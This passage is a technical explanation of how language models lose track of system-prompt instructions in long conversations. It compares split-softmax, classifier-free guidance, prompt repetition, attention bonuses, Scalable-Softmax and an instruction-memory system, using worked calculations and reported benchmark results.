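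$$\alpha'_{j}=\begin{cases}\dfrac{\pi^{k}}{\pi}\,\alpha_{j} & \text{if token } j \text{ is in the system prompt}\\[2ex]\dfrac{1-\pi^{k}}{1-\pi}\,\alpha_{j} & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

If the system prompt gets 1% of a head's attention and $k$ is 0.5, its share rises to $\sqrt{0.01}$, or 10%, and every other token keeps about 91% of its previous weight. The method slows dilution but doesn't stop it. If the conversation grows until the original share is 0.1%, the adjusted share falls to 3.2%.

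They compared split-softmax with two alternatives. One repeated the system prompt before some of the user's messages. The other, classifier-free guidance, runs the model with and without the system prompt and exaggerates the difference between the two predictions:

$$\log\hat p(w)=\log p_{\text{without}}(w)+a\,\big[\log p_{\text{with}}(w)-\log p_{\text{without}}(w)\big]$$

If a French word has a probability of 8% with the system prompt and 2% without it, setting $a$ to 1.5 raises it to 16%, before the probabilities are rescaled to add up to one. This requires running the model twice.

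All three methods made LLaMA2-chat-70B worse at MMLU exam questions as their strength increased, so Li and colleagues compared them at equal losses in accuracy. Over 16-turn conversations, split-softmax kept the model at least as close to its instructions as the other methods did and, unlike repetition, used no extra space in the context window. But the comparison used only five system prompts, and developers can't use split-softmax on a closed model because they can't change its attention weights.

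The methods also worked best at different stages. Guidance was very effective in the first round but much less effective later, perhaps because it can only magnify the influence the system prompt still has. Split-softmax did better than repetition early in the conversation, but repetition did better in later turns. Repetition's later advantage fits an effect of distance, because repetition places new copies of the system prompt near the later replies. Split-softmax helped even when the system prompt was still close, so some of its benefit can't come from undoing the effect of distance.

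### Boosting an instruction to answer in French

The bonus that Xiang used to test whether dilution makes a prompt's trace fade can also make models follow instructions better. In a test with almost the same instruction as the running example, Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct had to write 2,048 tokens under a system prompt to answer only in French. With the bonus at half strength, the share of outputs entirely in French rose from 31% to 94%.

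At this strength, the bonus multiplies the weight of each instruction token by the square root of the ratio of the number of tokens so far to the length of the prompt. For a five-token instruction followed by 20,000 other tokens, the factor is about 63. If all scores were otherwise equal, the instruction's share of attention would rise from 0.025% to about 1.6%.

Without a bonus, the larger Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct wrote entirely in French 84% of the time, and various bonuses raised this to between 94% and 100%. A constant bonus with the same average size worked as well as one that grew with distance. Results were similar in eight-turn conversations where the user wrote in English. The model stayed in French throughout 78% of conversations without a bonus, 84% and 91% with two strengths of the growing bonus, and 84% and 88% with the matching constant bonuses. Each condition had 32 conversations,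 so the gap between 88% and 91% is one conversation.

Xiang concludes that a bonus that increases attention to the instruction helps, but that it doesn't matter whether the bonus grows with distance. If dilution were the main reason models stop following the instruction, we would expect the growing bonus to do better over long texts, but this test could hardly have detected an advantage. The growing bonus is logarithmic and rises so slowly that, at half strength, it ends up only about 0.5 higher than a constant bonus with the same average. The instruction's weight relative to other tokens is then only about 1.6 times what it would be with the constant bonus. A longer test would not widen this gap, because the matching constant bonus would be larger too.

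The bonus also made the model write about the instruction itself. When the 1.5-billion-parameter model had to write a fixed number of tokens, the share of outputs that discussed the instruction in their second half rose from 19% to between 56% and 69%. Much of this was filler, written after the model had finished its story but had to keep writing. In the conversations, where replies could end naturally, most of the extra discussion was in the first reply. Replies were also about 10% shorter.

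*DIAL* (2026) avoids relying on distant text by using a trained adjustment to steer the model towards a desired concept at every token it writes. Over ten turns, this preserved the concept better than a prompt given only in the first turn, although the training had used only single-turn responses. A variant that read the concept from a line of text lost it from the second turn onwards when the line appeared only once. Training on longer conversations reduced drift but did not prevent this loss.

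### Scaling attention with length

Split-softmax and Xiang's bonus both single out the instruction. Scalable-Softmax, which Nakanishi proposed in 2025, is a more general remedy that makes attention more selective as the text grows, without marking any token as important. It multiplies every attention score by $s\ln n$, where $n$ is the number of tokens and $s$ is a constant.

By the earlier calculation, if one token scores 2 higher than each of $n$ others and the model multiplies all scores by $\beta$, the others together weigh $ne^{-2\beta}$ times as much as the best token. With $\beta=s\ln n$, this becomes

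$$n\,e^{-2s\ln n}=n^{1-2s}$$

This shrinks as the text grows whenever $s$ is greater than 0.5. The table compares the best token's share of attention for $s=0.6$ with its share under a fixed multiplier, chosen so that the two shares are equal at 2,000 tokens.

| Competing tokens | Fixed multiplier | Multiplier that grows with length |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 82% | 82% |
| 20,000 | 31% | 88% |
| 200,000 | 4% | 92% |

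The theorem that a prompt's trace must eventually vanish assumes that scores stay within fixed bounds, and with Scalable-Softmax they don't. Xiang therefore predicts that models using it will retain a prompt for longer, but did not measure this.

The scaling helps only if the instruction already scores higher than its competitors. If the French instruction scores 0.5 lower than some word in the question, its weight falls from 10% of that word's weight at 2,000 tokens to under 3% at 200,000. Sharper attention could then make the model ignore the instruction more completely. The method addresses competition from many irrelevant tokens, but not from a few high-scoring tokens, which did more harm in many of the earlier experiments.

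### Keeping instructions in a separate memory

Software can also treat standing instructions differently from the rest of a conversation. *Role-aware Heuristic Episodic Attention for Conversational LLMs* (Hong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a later version of the Rhea study mentioned earlier, describes a system that uses a small model to recognise standing instructions and copies them to the start of every prompt. To decide how much of the remaining history to include, the system compares the new question with the model's earlier replies. It includes closely related exchanges in full, compresses the replies in loosely related ones, and leaves out the others.

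The table shows how well Mistral-7B followed an early instruction with different parts of the system in place. The scores come from fixed rules and appear to be out of 10.

| What the model received | Adherence |
|---|---|
| Full history | 5.76 |
| Full history with compressed replies | 7.37 |
| Selected exchanges, without the instruction memory | 1.95 |
| Selected exchanges, with the instruction memory | 8.18 |

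Removing the instruction memory reduced adherence from 8.18 to 1.95. An instruction such as "start every answer with the letter O" has little in common with later questions, so the selection step tends to leave out the exchange that contains it. The model then can't follow the rule because the rule isn't in its input, so the drop doesn't measure forgetting over distance. Selecting text by topic is therefore dangerous for standing rules, much as careless summaries were for agents.

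Comparing the complete system with the full history is more informative, because both include the instruction. Adherence was 5.76 with the full history and 8.18 with the complete system, and compressing the replies alone accounted for two-thirds of the gain. In another comparison, adherence was 6.63 when all of the model's earlier replies were kept, 7.89 when all were discarded, and 8.18 when the system selected among them. This agrees with the evidence that a model's own replies can make it follow an instruction less well. But shorter replies also reduce dilution and distance, and Hong and colleagues trained their system on 40,000 conversations, which could also have improved its adherence.

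On a test with more than 60 turns, the system cut the average response time from 27.3 to 9.4 seconds and raised the quality score from 6.32 to 7.36 out of 10. In two-turn conversations, the extra processing made responses about 12% slower and did not improve quality.

The memory depends on the small model recognising lasting instructions. The model found 89% of them, but 38% of the messages it flagged were not lasting instructions. Missed instructions did much more harm than false alarms. Leaving all true instructions out of the memory lowered adherence to about 2.0, while adding one irrelevant message lowered it only to about 7.7.

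The published update rule adds instructions to the memory but never removes them. If a user asks for answers only in French and later asks for English, both instructions would stay at the start of every prompt.
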